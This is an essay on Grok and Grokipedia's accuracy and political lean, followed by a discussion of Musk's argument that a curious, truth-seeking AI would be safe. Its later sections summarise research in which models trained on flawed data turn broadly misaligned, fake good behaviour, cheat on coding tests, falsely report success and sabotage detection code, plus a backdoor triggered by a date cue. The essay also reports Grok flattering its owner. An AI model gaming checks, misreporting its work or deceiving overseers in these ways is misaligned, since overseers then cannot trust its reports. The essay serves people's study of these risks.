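Grok has never simply repeated Musk's views, as its "white genocide" fact-check showed. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which tested several companies' models, found that Grok was harsher on Musk's companies than any rival model was.

In November 2025 xAI released Grok 4.1, which made fewer factual errors than earlier versions in the company's own tests. Within days, users found Grok claiming that Musk was fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James, could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match, and rivalled Isaac Newton in intelligence. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". That is a fair description of asking whether he would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus (Grok said he would have), but Grok also flattered him when asked for ordinary comparisons.

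Several of Grok's factual errors had little to do with anyone's instructions. In April 2024, because many verified users were posting about an Iranian attack on Israel that had not happened, Grok wrote a headline about it for X. After Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 election, Grok wrongly told users that the Democrats had missed the deadline to replace him on the ballot in nine states. Top election officials in several states complained, and xAI changed Grok to send people with election questions to an official website. In September 2025, Grok named an innocent Canadian as the killer of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim that started with an X account posing as a television station.

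Two of these three mistakes came from X. On 11 July 2025 xAI had told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", which is sensible on its own, since newspapers make mistakes and have slants. But a chatbot that relies less on newspapers has to rely more on something else, and for breaking news Grok often relied on X, where anyone can post. These cases show that a chatbot willing to offend can still be wrong, but not that Grok makes more errors than ChatGPT, since every chatbot makes some and nobody collected these as a fair sample.

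Grok's looser limits also caused harm through image editing. From December 2025, users had it alter photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or bikinis. The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that Grok had put millions of sexualised images on X within days. The scandal is evidence of the harm that can result when a developer blocks too few requests, but it has little bearing on whether Grok's answers are true.

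### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI applied the same aim to an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Musk had long complained that Wikipedia was "woke", and in a post he called Grokipedia "a necessary step towards the xAI goal of understanding the Universe" (Engadget, *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*). It opened on 27 October with about 885,000 articles. According to Fortune (2025), Musk had explained a month earlier that Grok would read a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrite the page to correct it. This method assumes that Grok is already better than Wikipedia's editors at telling truth from falsehood.

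Grok left much of Wikipedia's text unchanged in Grokipedia. Some articles, including those on Lamborghini and the PlayStation 5, were nearly word-for-word copies, which Wikipedia's licence permits if the copier gives credit. Musk said the copying was intentional, and that the team had told Grok to start from Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared the two on heavily edited subjects. Grokipedia's articles were longer but had fewer references for their length. Many closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a sizeable minority differed, and those cited news outlets that leaned further right.

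For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, or 99.8% of the total, within three days of the launch and compared their text and citations with Wikipedia's. They found citations to sites that earlier research had rated as having very low credibility, including 42 to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. Such citations were a small share of the total, but a neo-Nazi forum is probably never the best source for facts about anything except itself.

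Reviewers found plain errors too. The article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's and added that her father had died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. Another article falsely claimed that there was legitimate scientific doubt about whether HIV causes AIDS. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its best-known critics, found that his entry contained both correct information missing from Wikipedia and things Grok had made up.

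### How Grokipedia writes about politicians

The most careful study of Grokipedia's politics, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), came out after the 2026 midterm elections. It compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 past and present Democratic and Republican politicians. For each sentence, a classifier model estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's "lean" is the first probability minus the second, averaged across its sentences, and the shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's.

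One example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law banning abortion once an embryo has a detectable heartbeat. Wikipedia reports that he signed it. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier put the probability that a conservative had written it at close to 100%. Both sentences are true, and Grokipedia's adds the useful fact that the heartbeat is typically detectable at about six weeks.

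Koch and Posztos first sampled the biographies of 1,162 politicians in February 2026. Grokipedia's version was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans, by 0.126 on average. It was further right for only 53% of Democrats, and their average difference was almost exactly zero. The results for the same politicians were nearly identical in November, even though xAI seems to have rewritten much of the site in between.

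This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found that a politician's ideology explained the pattern better than party. For 1,022 politicians they had a score based on votes in Congress, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. Wikipedia's lean rises by 0.210 for each point on this scale and Grokipedia's by 0.437, about twice as steeply. The shift from one to the other is roughly:

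shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

By this formula, a strong conservative with a score of 0.6 moves right by about 0.20, while an equally strong liberal at −0.6 moves left by about 0.07. The shift is zero at about −0.3, so moderate Democrats move slightly right and more liberal ones move left. Across the party, these shifts mostly cancel out. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

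They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum "rather than favoring a party". The formula's 0.067 complicates this a little, because it shifts everyone to the right and makes the stretch larger for conservatives. Musk could answer that this shift corrects a left-wing slant in Wikipedia. The study can't show whether he would be right, because it only compares the two encyclopedias with each other. The stretching is harder to defend as a correction, because writing about the most liberal politicians in a still more liberal voice would not fix a bias toward liberals.

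Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia helped Musk's allies. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in 2024 or 2026 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The average shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a small extra shift for Musk's allies, but it rules out one more than half as large as the shift other Republicans get.

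The study's main weakness, which Koch and Posztos acknowledge, is that the classifier cannot distinguish an article that takes a side from one that describes someone who does. An article that covers a conservative's positions in more detail may score as more conservative even if its tone is neutral. Wikipedia's slope suggests that this happens to some extent. The ideology scores also cover only members of Congress, leaving out 592 of the 1,614. Koch and Posztos did not test other language models, so the study cannot show whether the stretching comes from xAI's choices or would appear in any AI-written encyclopedia.

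### Who corrects Grokipedia

Grokipedia's readers can only suggest corrections through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them, whereas anyone can change most Wikipedia articles and argue about the changes in public. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, so it was largely approving its own edits.

Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions after about 25 April, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. To rule out that Grok was only avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a simple fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and it stayed in the queue with other users' identical requests. Spam was not the cause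 either, because 97% of all submissions were factual updates and Grok had previously accepted about three quarters of those. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the halt and found that none had changed.

Grokipedia's public edit history had also become unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, even where the new text seemed to include them. DiResta and Robertson still credited Grokipedia with "many well-structured and thorough articles" and thought that an AI-assisted encyclopedia could be valuable, particularly with people involved. They worried that its mistakes would spread. By March 2026, other AI systems, mainly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

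Grok began rechecking Grokipedia's articles and processing suggestions again in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), and xAI released a redesigned version of the site soon afterwards. In November Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, wrote that Grokipedia often adds context that Wikipedia lacks. He also found two articles about himself, one of which credited him with the career of a baseball coach of the same name.

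## Whether a truth-seeking AI would be safe

Grok's record is evidence about the accuracy and politics of a chatbot's answers. Musk's safety claim is about the goals of a future AI far more capable than people, so no chatbot's record can settle it. Musk took the danger seriously. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quotes him as telling Carlson that AI has a "not trivial" chance of destroying civilization.

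### Musk's argument

Musk gave Carlson the short version and expanded on it in an audio talk on Twitter on 14 July 2023. The safest AI, he said there, would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune (2023) has the quotation). In the unofficial transcript on Readwise, he explains that the AI should keep shrinking the gap between what it thinks is true and what is true, while accepting that it may never close it. His argument needs three premises:

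- Developers can make an AI that wants above all to understand the universe.
- Such an AI would find humanity more interesting than its absence.
- It would preserve what it finds interesting.

Musk spent most of his time talking about how interesting humanity is. He said that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than humanity, and that Mars, which he loves, was much duller than Earth.

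He also had two reasons for not simply teaching an AI right from wrong. Anyone who programs morality into an AI must decide whose morality to use. The attempt might also backfire, because an AI that learns what good behavior is also learns what the opposite would be. This is the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. According to the theory, an AI trained to behave well needs only a small push to start doing the opposite.

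Musk has since added to the list of values. In November 2025 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that AI should care about truth, beauty and curiosity, though he said of beauty only that "you know it when you see it" (the transcript is on The Singju Post). In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI with that mission would want to spread intelligence and consciousness, and would want to see where humanity goes. In October 2026 he again named truth and curiosity as the main principle in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, according to Huxiu's Chinese account, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"). In a Tablet magazine interview released on 1 December, he proposed that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole (covered in a separate Huxiu article whose headline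 also begins *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026).

Freedom is a bigger addition than beauty. An AI with that aim would care about people's choices directly, whether or not it found people interesting, which would answer several of the objections below. But freedom is also a moral value, so Musk would have to say whose freedom counts when two people want incompatible things. He hoped to avoid that question by making the AI curious.

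### What a curious AI might do with people

Scott Alexander replied to the Twitter talk three days later in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He liked the spirit of the plan, agreeing that programming one culture's morality into an AI "feels creepy", and thought that fixing today's values in place could prevent moral progress. He also called understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it was not the whole safety strategy.

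Alexander's main objection was that being interested in something is different from caring about it. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Interest also runs out. He wrote that scientists have built colonies of contented rats, but once they had seen what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before drowning.

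An AI also might not need living people to study. It could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and simulate the rest with little computing power, much as the game SimCity represents its residents by little more than their traffic preferences. Humans are easily more interesting than Mars, but Alexander asked what would happen if the AI decided that intelligent lizard-people were more interesting than humans.

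Patel raised a similar point with Musk in 2026, saying that humans may be more interesting than rocks but asking whether they are more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots or solar cells, and would lose the information humanity holds, including how it would have developed. Patel replied that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

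Musk's answer is good against an AI that would kill people for raw materials, since the Earth is a very small share of the solar system's mass. It is weaker against an AI that wants to run experiments. Observing history once is a poor way to learn cause and effect, and an AI that controlled the planet could interfere with human societies and compare the results. Whether it would prefer real people to simulations depends on what it wants to know. Crude simulations might be enough to learn general principles, but predicting exactly what humanity will do next might take more resources than watching it happen.

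Musk's favourite comparison is with chimpanzees, for which humans have set aside protected areas. Patel observed that humans have not tried to expand the chimpanzees' territory. Chimpanzees are endangered, mostly because people hunt them and clear their forests. Scientists also kept many of them in laboratories out of curiosity, and concern for the animals' welfare was a major reason they were moved out. The comparison supports the idea that a more powerful species may spare a weaker one, but more out of compassion than curiosity.

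### Whether anyone could build one

Alexander thought the plan would fail before any of this mattered, because developers do not know how to give an AI a particular goal. They reward some behavior and penalize other behavior, and many different goals can produce the behavior they reward. Suppose xAI rewards an AI for acting curious, and it finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. Three different goals could produce this behavior and would look the same during training. The AI might have learned to be curious in the way Musk intended. It might have learned to maximize its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might have learned to value complexity as information theory measures it, and by that measure random noise is more complex than people.

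Alexander accepted that every developer has this problem. He recommended that they first build AI that follows orders. Such AI is already useful for office work, so developers would get years of practice with it before the systems become dangerous. It could also help with safety research even if it found insects more interesting. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI built to be curious above all else would have no reason to stop.

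Alexander's own objection also applies to this proposal. A system that obeys in training may have learned to obey only when someone is checking, in which case "Stop!" will not work when it is most needed. Order-following also gives a lot of power to whoever gives the orders, which Musk has long worried about with Google and OpenAI. Alexander hoped that many people would have AIs with different instructions, so that no single goal would decide the future. His strongest point is that office workers will notice many failures of obedience while the stakes are low, whereas a wrong idea of curiosity could stay hidden until the AI is powerful enough to act on it.

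Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make harsher versions of the same two objections. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI, and that training one to seek truth does not make it care about truth. They argue that an AI that did care about truth above all else would still be lethal, because keeping humans happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. They grant that companies protecting their brands make "mealy-mouthed" chatbots and may bias some answers, but they think that whether a young AI talks in cautious corporate language has little bearing on what it will want as a superintelligence.

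They see Grok as early confirmation. xAI asked for a straight-talking truth-seeker, but Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and a later model looked up Musk's opinions. This is good evidence that xAI could not predict what its instructions would do. It is weaker evidence about goals, because in July 2025 Grok was largely following its instructions to match users' tone, and nobody had yet given it a deep desire for truth that could go wrong.

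The best defence of Musk is that he is comparing bad options. He told Patel that nobody could keep control of AI if it became a million times as intelligent as biological life. If he is right, AI will follow orders only temporarily, and developers must eventually choose what it will value once nobody can correct it. He acknowledged that his approach might fail: "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." An AI whose goal is to understand the universe has at least some reason to keep people around, and more reason than one whose goal is to maximise a company's profit. Alexander also wants AI to reason independently about morality one day, so part of his disagreement with Musk is about timing.

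Still, this argument only defends curiosity as better than a random or worse goal, without showing that it is better than a goal that includes human welfare. Musk seems to sense this, since he told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, and later proposed freedom. The argument also doesn't explain how xAI would instil the goal. Musk's most concrete answer was "debuggers" that trace an error or deception back through the model to its source in training, and he credited Anthropic with good work on this. Such tools would help with any goal, and most of the safety in his plan may depend on them.

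### Whether teaching an AI to say false things is dangerous

Musk also makes a narrower claim, which does not depend on curiosity. He told Patel that a "politically correct" AI, which has to accept incompatible axioms or say things it does not believe, could "go insane and do terrible things". His usual example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie, but the story illustrates at least as well that an AI may satisfy its orders in a way nobody wanted.

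Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found evidence for something like Musk's worry in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding help in which the code contained an undisclosed security flaw, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned", such as that AI should enslave humans or that it would invite Nazi leaders to dinner. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The later version of the study in Nature reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

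In one control, the user in the training examples said that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the bad code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Without that explanation, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip a flaw into a stranger's program.

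OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), is closer to Musk's case because it used false answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers separated the model's internal activity into patterns and found one, which they called a "toxic persona", that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced such answers. Training on only about 120 good examples brought one misaligned model back to normal. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect advice, the share of wrong examples needed to cause misalignment was between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

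Musk was right that teaching an AI falsehoods in one area can make it dangerous in others, and the effect was larger than most researchers expected. He thought this would happen because contradictions would break the AI's reasoning, as they did HAL's. He was wrong about that mechanism, or at least it did not appear when Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on bad medical, financial and sports advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The models took on a nastier character and gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, but 99% of their answers remained coherent.

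For the same reason, the experiments do not show that politically cautious answers are dangerous. A chatbot that declines to praise Trump, or gives only one side on the electoral college, is acting like a nervous or partisan assistant, which is very different from one that sabotages its users. Political questions are also a small share of what a chatbot trains on. The original GPT-4o, which had been through OpenAI's usual fine-tuning, was the well-behaved model in the comparison. None of these studies tested training on politically cautious answers, so they do not rule out a smaller effect. The results would be a reason to worry if a developer rewarded a model for asserting things it had good reason to think false. The same would be true if xAI retrained Grok to deny well-supported claims that Musk disliked.

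Patel thought politics was a distraction from a more common way of teaching AI to deceive. Developers now train models heavily on tasks such as coding, where a program checks the result, and a model can earn the reward by deleting the test or falsely reporting success. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel answered that a model can get the physics right and still deceive people about what it did. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) supports him. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to fake good behavior, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.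 As with the security class, the wider misalignment depended more on what the behavior implied about the model's character than on the behavior itself.

### The Waluigi effect revisited

In 2023 Alexander saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect. He wrote that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and that the resulting chatbot refused to say nice things about Hitler and showed no sign of flipping and quoting *Mein Kampf*. Two years later, however, training on 6,000 pieces of flawed code was enough to make a successor to that chatbot choose Nazis as dinner guests. A well-trained model evidently retains a usable representation of the opposite character, and a fairly small amount of further training can bring it out.

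But those experiments pushed models towards bad behavior. Under the Waluigi theory, as Musk used it, training an AI to be good itself creates the risk. The closest test is *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the original. The model had learned about the evil version from its earlier training data, and training on good goals had led it to the character. This makes Alexander's dismissal look too confident, though the result depended on a character who is famously both good and evil, and on a cue that pointed to the evil version. It also gives some support to Musk's worry, which Huxiu reports he raised with Isaacson, that an AI could absorb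 hostility from stories in which AI destroys humanity.

Even a strong Waluigi effect would not favour Musk's plan over its rivals. Alexander pointed out that if training an AI to be good can produce an evil one, training it to be curious can produce one that hates interesting things. Such an AI would prefer moon rocks to people and might sterilise the Earth to get more rocks like them.
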